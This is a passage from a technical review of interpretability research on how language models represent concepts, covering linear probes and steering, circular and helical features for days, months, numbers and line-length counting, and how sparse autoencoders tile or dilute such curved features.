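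They also demonstrated representation engineering on a full-sized model, Llama-3-8B. A linear classifier separated true statements about the languages people speak from altered versions with over 95% accuracy in all the middle and late layers. Putting two false statements before a sentence, instead of two true ones, reduced the probability of the correct answer by a factor of 4.55. The researchers then took the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements and added three times that vector to the activations at layer 11. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false statements. The vector was therefore useful for control as well as detection, though the test covered only one type of fact and the researchers chose the layer after preliminary experiments. *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) applies vectors of this kind to character traits.

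### Is there room for every concept?

A model can represent all its concepts as directions only if it has enough dimensions. The capacity theorem by Garg and colleagues, discussed earlier, bounds the number needed to read out m features linearly when at most k are active at once. For a fixed error tolerance, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough, and the lower bound is slightly smaller, on the order of (k² / log k) × log(m/k).

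The table compares k² log m with the smaller requirement for a nonlinear decoder. It omits constants, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| | Linear readout: k² log m | Nonlinear readout: k log(m/k) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 active out of a million | 1,382 | 115 |
| 20 active out of a million | 5,526 | 216 |
| 10 active out of a trillion | 2,763 | 253 |

With linear readout, squaring the total number of features m, from a million to a trillion, takes fewer extra dimensions than doubling k, the number active at once. So the total number of concepts a model represents is a much smaller obstacle than the number active at once.

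Linear readout needs more dimensions than nonlinear decoding because a fixed dot product has to give the right answer whichever other features are active. A nonlinear decoder can correct for interference from those features by finding the combination of feature strengths with the smallest total that reproduces the whole activation. To prove the lower bound for linear readout, Garg and colleagues use a matrix whose entry in row i, column j is the reading of probe i when only feature j is active. Accurate readout requires values near 1 on the diagonal and near 0 elsewhere. A matrix that close to the identity must have high rank, but the rank of this matrix can't exceed the number of dimensions. With too few dimensions, every sufficiently large group of features therefore contains a pair that interfere. A theorem about graphs then implies that some single probe picks up interference from at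 least 2k features. At least k of those errors have the same sign, so when those k features are active together, the total error exceeds the tolerance.

The theorem answers the objection that there are too few directions for all the concepts, but it is not evidence that networks use them. The k² term could even be evidence against linear readout in passages that involve many concepts, where a network could save space by decoding over several steps. Garg and colleagues also show that the vector that writes a feature can be almost at right angles to the one that reads it, unless both are close to length one. We may therefore learn little from a good probe direction about how the model stores the concept.

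### From some concepts to all of them

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), but argues that examples of linear concepts don't establish the strong version. Smith thinks the best reason to believe in linear representations is that people have found so many robust examples. One is a direction that controls whether a chat model refuses a request. Another is Golden Gate Claude, from the bottom-up programme, a version of Anthropic's model in which researchers increased the activation of a dictionary latent for the bridge. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) reports a more recent dictionary result, which Garg and colleagues cite for its causal explanations of how a model writes poems and answers basic questions.

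These examples would exist whether all concepts are directions or only some are. Suppose researchers look for 200 concepts picked at random in a model and publish every direction they find. They would publish about 100 if half of the model's concepts are directions, and 200 if all of them are. Someone who sees only the published directions can't tell which kind of model they came from without knowing how many attempts failed.

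Failed steering is also hard to interpret. In the discussion under *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a researcher who had evaluated steering vectors at scale reported that steering worked poorly for many concepts, and took this as weak evidence that they were not linear. But poor examples or the wrong layer can also make a vector fail. A network might even store everything as directions, many of which correspond to nothing a person would recognise. The same researcher doubted that existing methods could distinguish this from the strong version being false.

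The tools also introduce a selection effect, because a difference in means and a sparse autoencoder both produce directions whatever the shape of the data. A linear probe can fail, but it succeeds too easily when there are few examples. Llama-3-8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so a probe with a bias term can fit any labelling of 4,097 points unless they all lie on one hyperplane. Accuracy on new examples is therefore the minimum evidence, and even that shows only that a threshold along some direction can separate the labels, not that the concept has a single direction.

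Jake Mendel's 2024 post *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, suggests that sparse autoencoders may succeed by finding clusters in a model's activations, even if the activations aren't organised around a list of concepts. In a space where the distance between two sentences is the difference in their meaning, sentences about blue boats would be close to sentences about other blue things and to sentences about other boats. A method that looks for clusters would find "blue" and "boat", although the space was organised only by distance. The experiments on randomised language models described earlier fit this suggestion. Mendel adds that the better dictionaries become at reconstruction and description, the more likely it is that their latents are the right units.

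He also objects that superposition leaves out where the directions lie relative to one another. Related features lie close together, and the days of the week lie in order around a circle, so the arrangement carries information beyond the directions being nearly orthogonal. A full list of labelled latents would therefore not fully describe the activations.

The main reply to these doubts is that keeping information linearly accessible is useful to a network, because the next layer can then read it in a single step. A commenter on Smith's post argues more specifically that when a layer has to combine several properties, it helps to keep them in separate subspaces. If the layer also has to make a yes-or-no decision about one of them, the decision boundary defines a single direction. Without that decision, the property could occupy several dimensions.

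The next layer's need for linear access is a good reason to expect directions for the distinctions that layer uses, but a weaker reason to expect one direction per concept. If the days of the week lie on a circle, a dot product and a threshold can still separate the weekend from the working week. A transformer layer can also compute nonlinear functions, since it usually contains two matrices with an activation function between them. Smith calls the choice between kinds of representation an empirical question, and in a later review of his post he wrote that he should have called the strong version wrong outright. He still considers sparse autoencoders useful for exploration, though not for finding a model's "ground truth" variables.

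One search gives a rough indication of how common the exceptions are. A coauthor of the paper that found the circles describes it in a comment on Mendel's post. The team grouped dictionary latents with similar atoms, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and inspected plots of the results. Of about 2,000 groups from the model Mistral-7B, only those for the days of the week and the months of the year seemed clearly interesting. The search could have missed any shape that the dictionary had not captured or that was not visible in a flat plot.

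## Which concepts are stored as circles and curves?

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in Mistral-7B. They also defined when a circle counts as a single feature and tested whether models use these circles to calculate.

### When a circle is one feature

Every point in a plane has two coordinates, so a circular feature might be no more than two ordinary features that someone has plotted together. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits its coordinates into two parts, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

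- The parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Their example is the latitude and longitude of a place.
- The feature is a mixture. For some inputs b stays fixed and only a varies, and these inputs are separate from the rest. Their example is dog breeds with one axis per breed, where a poodle has a value of zero on every other axis.

A circle is irreducible because it meets neither condition. Its coordinates are not independent, since the vertical one must be 0 when the horizontal one is 1, and rotating the axes doesn't change this because a circle looks the same from every angle. It isn't a mixture either, because no straight line contains more than two of its points.

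Real activations rarely fit such definitions exactly, so the researchers measure how close they come. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b (how much knowing one reveals about the other) across all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow band around a straight line. An irreducible feature should have a low mixture index and a high separability index, since a higher separability index means the feature is less separable.

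### Finding the circles

Sparse autoencoders can help find circular features even though each atom is a single direction. Two atoms can span the plane containing a circle, but both would have to be active for almost every point on it, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Engels and colleagues expected training to produce many atoms in the plane instead, each close in direction to its neighbours, so they searched groups of similar atoms.

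Sorting about 25,000 atoms from one layer of GPT-2 into 1,000 groups, and inspecting roughly half of the groups, revealed three that formed circles in calendar order, for days, months and the years of the twentieth century. No circle for years was found in Mistral-7B. The order is unlikely to be due to chance, because seven points on a circle have 360 possible orders, counting rotations and mirror images as the same, and twelve points have almost 20 million. Positions between the points on Mistral's circles also made sense, with tokens for "weekend" falling between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

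The two indices gave less clear evidence than the plots. When the researchers ranked the 1,000 GPT-2 groups by a score combining both indices, days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. A different way of combining them put months 105th. The researchers couldn't tell whether the other high-scoring groups were features that nobody had yet interpreted.

The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured intensity, which set the circle's radius, so the researchers suggest that the whole shape is best thought of as a cone.

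### Calculating with days and months

Engels and colleagues wrote 49 prompts about days, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 about months, such as "Four months from January is", to test whether models use the circles. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the day prompts and 143 of the month prompts correctly, and Mistral-7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about what guessing would give (7 and 12), so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

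For the two larger models, the researchers edited the circle by training a probe that maps the activation at the day token to a point on a circle. They moved that point from one day to another and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. If the point moves from Monday to Thursday, the answer should also move by three days. In early layers, this edit had almost the same effect as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the new day, and it usually worked better than replacing the top five principal components. The circle is therefore enough to determine the day when the rest of the activation is averaged. The models may still have other ways to compute the answer, which this test would miss because the averaging would disable them.

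In a further test on Mistral, the researchers put the point at many places in the plane, from the centre out to twice the circle's radius. The pattern of answers implied that the angle encodes the day. They also took a late-layer activation and subtracted everything that the starting day and the number of days could explain separately. What remained formed a clear circle, arranged by the day the model should predict.

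At layer 8 of Mistral, where the researchers had trained both, the plane from the sparse dictionary worked nearly as well as the probe. They measured each edit by the model's raw score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so a more negative number means a stronger edit. The probe averaged −2.58 and the dictionary's plane −2.01. When they applied both at layer 6, the probe had almost no effect (0.029), while the dictionary's plane reached −2.32. In this one comparison, in one model, the bottom-up method (the dictionary) found a more robust plane than the top-down one (the probe).

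Mistral's errors, which Engels and colleagues list, also fit a circle. Thirteen of its 18 wrong answers about days were exactly one day early, and 17 of its 19 wrong answers about months were one month early. A small error in angle would produce mistakes like these. By contrast, 18 of Llama's 20 wrong answers about days were "Tuesday" or "Thursday", which suggests a bias toward those words more than a small error in angle.

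Seven isolated points are weaker evidence than a full circle. A band of the width the researchers used can always contain two of the seven points, or 29%, but at most about 22% of an evenly filled circle. They therefore checked for values between the days. In a late layer of Mistral, "very early on Monday" was closer to Sunday and "very late on Monday" was closer to Tuesday, as they would have to be on a continuous circle of time.

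### Numbers on a helix

Numbers have a size, and their digits repeat in cycles as you count up. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters encode both. They fitted the activation for a number a with nine terms: a itself, plus cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The first term gives a line, and each cosine and sine pair gives a circle that repeats every T numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they call the full shape a generalised helix.

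The models appear to add by rotation. To compute 37 + 25 on the circle with a period of 10, they start at 7/10 of a turn and advance by 5/10. The result is one full turn plus 2/10, so the last digit is 2. On the circle with a period of 100, they move from 37/100 to 62/100 of a turn. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that rotation is more accurate than adding lengths along a line, and preliminary tests indicated that GPT-J, one of the three models, would be considerably less accurate with its linear component alone.

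The fit was tested by replacing the activation for one number with the fitted helix for another and measuring how much this raised the model's score for the new answer. The helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation. The circles without the line raised it by 6.83, the first nine principal components by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect, so the flexibility of the fit does not explain the result.

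The helix did less well outside addition. The principal components did better for integer division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, so the activations probably contain more structure that these tasks use. The researchers also did not find out how the model turns two helices into a third. Rotation requires products, as in cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, and they could not isolate where the network computes these products.

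### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces a curved representation through the whole computation that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, uses to place line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens without their character counts. In one prompt, the lines have an implied limit of 50 characters, and the last line has reached 42 after "called". The next word, with its space and full stop, would add ten more, so the model should start a new line.

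Attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, start counting the characters since the last line break in the first two layers. Each head makes a rough estimate by multiplying the number of tokens by an average length of about four characters, then correcting for unusually long or short tokens. In the first layer, each head's output lies almost on a single ray. The rays point in different directions and matter at different stages of the line, so the sum of the outputs is a curve. Together, the five main heads in the first layer explain 93% of the variation in the count (R² = 0.93), and eleven heads across both layers explain 97%.

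Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages form a curve, called a feature manifold, that twists through about six dimensions, which contain 95% of the variation. A linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, so someone using only the probe would have concluded that the model stores the count along a line. The researchers started with one-dimensional probes and made little progress. They found the curve through latents from a sparse dictionary, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 characters.

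The model uses this curve. The researchers could change whether the model broke the line by replacing the average activation for one count with the average for another in only the six dimensions. Deleting those dimensions had a large effect on predictions only where the next token was a line break.

The model then compares the count with the line width. The activation at each line-break token represents the length of the line it ends as a position on a second curve. An attention head scores an earlier token by applying one matrix to the current activation and another to the earlier one, then taking the dot product of the results. In certain heads, these matrices rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads therefore attend to the previous line break when the current line is almost full.

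A single circle can illustrate the twist. Suppose a character count i lies at angle iθ and a line width k at angle kθ. If the head rotates the count by 5θ, the dot product is cos((k − i − 5)θ), which is highest when five characters remain, whatever the width. On a straight line, the dot product would multiply the two numbers. A count of 42 with a width of 50 would give 2,100, while a count of 100 with a width of 150 would give 15,000, even though the second line of text has more room left. It is also hard to keep 150 values apart on a straight line without making some activations very long.

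One such head produces similar output whether 5 or 17 characters remain, so the model adds the outputs of several heads with different offsets to distinguish the two cases. The sum traces a new curve for the number of characters remaining, with 92% of its variation in two dimensions.

The last step compares the characters remaining, r, with the length of the next word, w, because the line should break when w is greater than r. Near the end of the model, the representations of r and w curve only moderately and lie in almost perpendicular subspaces. With the two quantities on separate axes, a flat boundary can separate breaks from non-breaks, so the decision needs only a dot product and a threshold. When the researchers applied such a boundary to real text, it had a 91% chance of ranking a true line break above another token. They didn't establish how the model combines the widths of several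 earlier lines, or how it handles a next word that takes several tokens.

They also used the mechanism to predict a mistake the model would make. Some of the counting heads attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in files that compare versions of code. Inserting "@@" into the prompt diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the prediction of a line break, which had a probability of 0.79 without the insertion. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and most of those with the strongest effects were related to code or delimiters.

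### Line counting in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated part of the study on models with public weights. The researchers wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters, checked how often each model predicted the line breaks, and trained linear probes at every layer to predict the character count.

| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | Best R² of a linear probe | Layer |
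|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% across four sizes | 0.363 | 6 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 |

In the stronger models, the counts lay in order along smooth curves, and three principal components usually contained over 93% of the variation. Size alone did not explain which models could do the task. The largest GPT-2 predicted 19.7% of the line breaks, far fewer than the smaller Pythia-410m, and T-Tech suspects that the difference comes from how much formatted text was in each model's training data. A count that a probe can read is also not enough for good predictions, since the two Pythia models had similar probe scores but the larger one predicted nearly twice as many line breaks.

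Anthropic's model is therefore not the only one that represents character counts as curves, but the evidence that open models use these curves is much weaker. T-Tech calls the probe results correlational, and did not edit the curves or look for attention heads that twist them. It also used only one line width, about 150 characters, so the number of characters so far determines the number remaining, and the curve could represent either one. In Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the curve makes a full turn in about 155 characters, close to the line width. Gurnee and colleagues could separate the count so far from the count remaining because they varied the width from 15 to 150 characters.

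### Why text produces circles

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace these shapes to how often words appear together. They begin with word embeddings, an older kind of model that gives each word one fixed vector and learns only from pairs of nearby words. With enough dimensions, the dot product of the vectors for words i and j is approximately

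log [P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))]

Here P(i, j) is how often the two words occur near each other, and P(i)P(j) is how often they would do so by chance. The result is positive for words that occur near each other more often than chance and negative for words that do so less often.

Suppose the dot product of each season's vector is 2 with itself, 0 with the seasons next to it and −2 with the opposite season. Dot products determine all lengths and angles, so only one arrangement is possible, apart from rotations and reflections. Winter and summer must point in opposite directions, with spring and autumn at right angles to both. The four seasons therefore form a square, in calendar order, although the model's only information about the calendar is which words occur together.

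The same reasoning applies to the months if their association depends only on how far apart they are in the year. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry and find that it describes Wikipedia text well. They prove that the vectors must then consist of pairs of sine and cosine waves. The first pair completes one cycle per year, the second completes two, and so on. If the association decays exponentially with distance, the variance of the nth pair is proportional to 1/(1 + σ²π²n²), where σ is the range of the decay in half-years. When σ is 1, the first pair has 3.7 times the variance of the second and 8.3 times that of the third. A plot of the top two components therefore shows a circle, and the faster waves add ripples in the other dimensions.

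Years and other sequences with two ends form an open, rippled curve, like the one for character counts. The waves can also add up to an approximately straight line, which gets straighter as more waves are added. This explains how a linear probe can recover dates from a curved representation. So a successful probe for a date or a location doesn't show whether the model stores it on a line or on a curve.

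When the researchers removed all the statistics on pairs of months, the remaining text still produced a circle in the correct order, so the circle does not depend on the months occurring together. (They left "May" out of this analysis, presumably because it is also a verb.) Words like "ski" and "beach" occur more often with some months than with others. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but the words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

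The proofs cover only word embeddings. The predicted shapes also match activations in large language models, but that evidence is empirical, and the theory doesn't explain how context changes a representation. The statistics can explain why GPT-2 has a circle, but not why a model can calculate with one.

According to Gurnee and colleagues, Modell and colleagues (2025) explain these curves by proposing that the cosine between two activations encodes how far apart the corresponding values are within the concept. Modell and colleagues found rippled curves, shaped like the seam of a baseball, for colours, dates and years. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the symmetry argument to other shapes, including a sphere on which language models represent objects in the night sky.

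Karkada and colleagues argue that the same process produces a direction when a property has two values and a circle when its values form a cycle. They build on earlier work by some of the same researchers, which showed that yes-or-no properties such as gender produce parallel differences between word vectors. If they are right, curves should appear wherever a concept has ordered values, as time, place, colour and quantity do.

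### What the circles refute

All of these curves lie in flat subspaces, with two dimensions for a circle of days, about six for the character count and nine at most for the number helix. Engels and colleagues agree with Olah that such features are linear in that sense. They use "non-linear" only to mean that the flat subspace has more than one dimension. Their revised superposition hypothesis has almost the same form as the original:

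x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …

Each fᵢ is now a short list of numbers, such as the two coordinates of a day, and each Vᵢ is a matrix that places the list in its own subspace. The subspaces are nearly at right angles, as the directions were before. The assumption that concepts combine by addition still holds. In the number experiments, for example, the activation at the last token fits a sum of the helices for a, b and a + b. Length still represents strength in the sense of how intensely the text is about a weekday, but the angle encodes which weekday it is.

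Circular features contradict the assumption that each concept has one direction, although someone could still save it by counting the two coordinates as separate concepts, as with the time of day earlier. Engels and colleagues describe their own hypothesis as stricter than the original for this reason. The objection to splitting the circle is that neither coordinate means anything alone. The two always occur together, each limits the values of the other, and any rotated pair of axes would describe the circle equally well. Irreducibility formalizes this objection, though Engels and colleagues concede that their definition concerns statistics, not how the model uses the feature.

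Goodfire objects that a flat subspace leaves out too much, because distances along a curve carry meaning that directions do not express. On a circle of radius 1, the straight-line distance is 0.87 from Monday to Tuesday and 1.95 from Monday to Thursday, so the three-day gap appears only about 2.2 times as long as the one-day gap. Measured around the circle, it is exactly three times as long. The problem is worse for the character count. As the gap between two counts grows, the cosine between their vectors falls below zero and then becomes positive again, so a higher cosine does not reliably mean closer counts. A list of six directions also wouldn't show that nearly all the points in their subspace correspond to no count.

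The line-breaking study supports both positions, but on different questions. The attention heads twist the curves with ordinary matrices and the last step uses a flat boundary, so the network needs no special operation to read a curved feature. This supports Olah's position. But Gurnee and colleagues could explain why those matrices work only after they knew the curve's shape and the order of the counts along it. So activations can still be written as a sum of features when one of them is multidimensional, but a list of directions doesn't fully explain that feature.

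Nobody knows how many features are curved, so these examples don't refute the claim that nearly all features have a single direction. The automatic test that Engels and colleagues used covered only planes formed by neighbouring principal components, so it could easily have missed a curve that needs six dimensions, like the one for character counts.

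## What does a sparse autoencoder do with a curved feature?

A sparse autoencoder can represent a circle with a few atoms that span its plane, or it can divide the circle into pieces and represent each with its own atom. Training usually leads to the second solution, as Engels and colleagues expected.

### Seven weekdays, seven atoms

Suppose a model stores the weekdays at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and 51.4 degrees between neighbours. ReLU keeps latents from being negative, so two atoms can reconstruct only the points in the wedge between them. Covering the whole plane takes at least three atoms, for example at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, whereas two at right angles would be enough if latents could be negative. With these three atoms, Monday needs one active latent because it lies along the atom at 0 degrees, and each of the other six days needs two.

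With seven atoms, one pointing at each day, every day needs only one active latent. The encoder can keep the other six at zero with a threshold. Monday has a dot product of 1 with its own direction and 0.62 (the cosine of 51.4 degrees) with the directions for Tuesday and Sunday. Its dot products with the other four directions are negative, so any threshold between 0.62 and 1 leaves only Monday's latent active.

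| Equally spaced atoms | Active latents, added over the seven days | Latent values, added over the seven days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 13 | 8.9 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 |

All three dictionaries can reconstruct the days exactly, so reconstruction error doesn't distinguish them. The L1 penalty is proportional to the last column and is lowest for seven atoms. No dictionary can have a lower penalty, because arrows of length 1 need a total weight of at least 1 to add up to another arrow of length 1. TopK has no such penalty, but it allows only a fixed number of active latents, so using one latent for a day instead of two leaves another available for a different concept in the text. Under either rule, splitting the circle is the better solution unless the extra atoms are more useful elsewhere.

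The latents are easy to label because each stands for one day. But the labels don't show that the days lie in the same plane or that Sunday is next to Monday.

### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied which solution dictionaries adopt in practice. They assume that an activation is a sum of points from a few feature manifolds:

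x = m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + …

Here mᵢ is a point on manifold i, such as Tuesday on the circle of days, and only a few of the model's many manifolds contribute to any one activation. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, this is the linear representation hypothesis. The researchers treat the sum as a working model and don't claim that networks obey it exactly. A dictionary can represent one of these manifolds in three ways:

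- Capture: a small, fixed group of atoms reconstructs every point on the manifold to within a set error. The group may have no more atoms than the manifold's subspace has dimensions, which is two for a circle.
- Tiling: each atom covers its own region of the manifold, and atoms for different regions are rarely active together. (Bhalla and colleagues call this "shattering" and use "tiling" for dilution as well.)
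- Dilution: several atoms are active at each point, in overlapping groups that change along the manifold, so the total is much larger than the number of dimensions.

The seven weekday atoms are an example of tiling. The three atoms at 120 degrees come close to capture, but the definition allows only two atoms. An autoencoder with nonnegative latents therefore can't strictly capture a circle centred on the origin, however well it trains.

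Bhalla and colleagues also prove that good reconstruction implies capture under certain conditions. Let μ be the largest overlap (absolute dot product) between any two atoms in the dictionary, and suppose that some k atoms span exactly the manifold's k-dimensional subspace. If μ < 1/(2k − 1) and the reconstruction error is small, those k atoms alone reconstruct the manifold with a similarly small error. For a circle, the limit on μ is 1/3, so any two atoms must be at least 70.5 degrees apart. For the six-dimensional curve of character counts, it is 1/11, or about 0.09. This limit is strict, since 32,768 random directions in 4,096 dimensions would include a pair that overlaps by about 0.1.

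The theorem excludes split circles in advance, because at least two of any three atoms in a plane overlap by 0.5 or more. It therefore doesn't predict that training will lead to capture. It also assumes an idealised encoder that selects atoms one at a time and can give them negative weights.

The researchers built artificial data from 48 known manifolds to see which solutions training actually finds. They used six versions each of circles, spheres, doughnut surfaces, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. Each manifold had its own random subspace in a 128-dimensional space, and each data point was the sum of points from four manifolds. They trained TopK autoencoders on two million of these data points, with 512 latents of which between 3 and 25 were kept active.

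With few active latents, unrelated manifolds shared atoms, and each manifold was split among atoms. A moderate number produced compact groups of atoms that spanned the manifolds' subspaces. With many active latents, redundant atoms were active at every point and the dictionary diluted the manifolds. The best number is less clear, because the capture score peaked near 4 active latents but the groups of atoms were easiest to recognise with about 8 to 16. The higher range fits the number of dimensions better, since four of these manifolds have between ten and eleven dimensions in total on average, and four latents can't reconstruct them all. In a real model, nobody knows how many manifolds are active at once or how many dimensions they have, so this calculation can't guide the choice.

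### Dilution in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues ran a test on activations from layer 19 of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote or collected a set of texts for each of nine concepts, including days, years, colours, temperature and age. Each set varies a single concept. The temperature set, for example, has 150 sentences of the form "Today it's … degrees Fahrenheit outside". They trained 25 autoencoders of five designs: L1, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which trains smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one. They then analysed the 16 that explained more than 85% of the variation in the activations.

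Bhalla and colleagues then picked atoms one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variation in the manifold, and measured how well the group reconstructed it. If a dictionary captures a manifold, this score should stop rising once the group has as many atoms as the manifold has dimensions. On average across concepts and autoencoder designs, it kept rising well past that point. They conclude that current autoencoders dilute manifolds. A few manifolds could still be captured, but the average rules out capture as the usual outcome.

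Individual latents still responded selectively. On the curve for years, some were active once every ten years, so they represented the last digit, while others represented the decade. On the circle of days, different latents responded most strongly to different days. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary for general readers, gives an example from the temperature curve, where a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end and a latent for extreme heat is active at the other. Each label is reasonable, but a reader couldn't tell from the labels that both latents belong to one scale.

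Dilution may also explain why two autoencoders trained on the same activations often learn different atoms. A circle has no natural starting point, so it can be divided in many ways that reconstruct it equally well. When Bhalla and colleagues compared their dictionaries, the atoms matched only weakly, but the latent values matched strongly when the comparison was limited to points on one manifold. So the dictionaries preserved much the same shape but divided it differently.

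Goodfire has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells a platform for inspecting and changing AI models. Its *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) promotes curved representations as "a crucial frontier" for understanding and controlling those models. Goodfire staff carried out the Llama study with researchers from several universities. Outside work supports the general finding that dictionaries split curves. Engels and colleagues discovered circles by grouping atoms, and Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found latents that each covered a range of character counts. The more specific result, that five designs dilute manifolds instead of capturing them, comes from Goodfire's own experiments, which others can repeat using the company's published code.

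### Putting the pieces back together

If a dictionary has split a manifold among several atoms, a researcher can try to group them by direction, as Engels and colleagues did. This can work for neighbouring tiles such as Monday and Tuesday, which have a cosine of 0.62. But Monday and Thursday have a cosine of −0.90, and two atoms that capture a circle may be at right angles. A low cosine therefore doesn't show that two atoms belong to different concepts.

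Bhalla and colleagues looked at when latents are active instead. They recorded each latent as on (+1) or off (−1) and fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

probability of a pattern ∝ exp(sum of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all pairs + sum of hᵢsᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the state of latent i, hᵢ accounts for how often it is on, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly latents i and j depend on each other after accounting for all the others. If nothing else influences them, a coupling of 1 makes two latents about 7.4 times as likely to be in the same state as in opposite states. Capture should produce positive couplings within a group, because the group's atoms are active together. Tiling should produce negative couplings, because when one tile is active, the rest are not. Dilution should produce a mixture of both. The size of a coupling can therefore show that two atoms are related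 even if they are never active together.

The researchers compared five measures of relatedness on nine latents, the top three for each of colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings separated the three concepts cleanly, and so did a simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is. Cosine similarity between atoms and correlation between the latents' values both failed. The test was small, and the researchers had used labelled examples to choose the latents. The simpler measure would presumably fail for pure tiling, where two atoms from the same manifold are never active together.

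The Ising method, applied without labels to a whole BatchTopK dictionary, recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a manifold that the researchers had not been looking for, which represents the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They still call such grouping "possible but unreliable", because many latents respond to more than one thing, which blurs the pattern of activity. The method is least reliable under dilution, the regime where they found real dictionaries to be, because mixed positive and negative couplings don't form a clear group.

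### Larger dictionaries, finer tiles

The usual remedy for missing concepts is a larger dictionary. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, another study from Goodfire, explain how manifolds could make this remedy inefficient. They treat training as a budget problem. An autoencoder has N latents to divide among features, and nᵢ of them go to feature i, which occurs with frequency pᵢ. The best division minimises

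p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

where Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss that remains on feature i when it has nᵢ latents. An ordinary one-dimensional feature that is either present or absent needs one latent, and a second brings no benefit. A dictionary with N latents should then learn the N most common features, and doubling its size should double the number it finds.

A sparse autoencoder can keep assigning more latents to the same manifold because each one reduces the loss a little further. For points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, exact reconstruction requires latent values that sum to an average of 1.27 with four equally spaced atoms, 1.05 with eight, and 1.006 with 24. When Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on a circle, the loss kept falling until the dictionary had dozens of latents.

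To find out when this becomes a problem, they assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and that n latents reduce the loss on a feature to 1/n^β. A large α means that rare features are very rare, and a small β means that extra latents keep reducing the loss on a feature even when it already has many. The total loss is lowest when one more latent would reduce it equally whichever feature it went to. That makes nᵢ, the number of latents given to the i-th feature, proportional to 1/i^((1+α)/(1+β)).

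If β is larger than α, this falls off slowly, so the latents spread over many features and the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, the most common manifolds take up most of the latents, and the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a dictionary 100 times larger would find only about 32 times as many features. This would affect Anthropic's estimate of how much larger its dictionary needed to be, which was based on San Francisco's coffee shops and assumes that extra latents go to new concepts.

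A single manifold can be enough to cause the problem. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold with a small β, and every other feature needed only one latent. An autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents were all used to represent the manifold.

The calculation assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that different features lie in perpendicular subspaces. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real dictionaries violate both assumptions. They also don't know α or β for a real model, so they leave open whether existing autoencoders scale this badly.

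In one of their experiments, the points also varied in distance from the origin, between 0.5 and 2. The ReLU autoencoders then no longer tiled the manifold, and adding latents soon stopped helping. Real circles probably vary in this way, since Engels and colleagues found that the intensity of a weekday sets the radius of its circle, so autoencoders may not tile them either.

The weekday example suggests a reason. The Monday latent could use the encoder row (3.33, 0) and a bias of −2.33, so that it outputs 1 for Monday and 0 for every other day at their usual strengths. If Monday appears at half its usual strength, the sum is negative and the latent stays at zero. If Tuesday appears at twice its usual strength, the Monday latent wrongly outputs 1.8. Without the bias, the latent would respond to Monday at every strength, but it would be active over half the circle, which is too wide for a tile.

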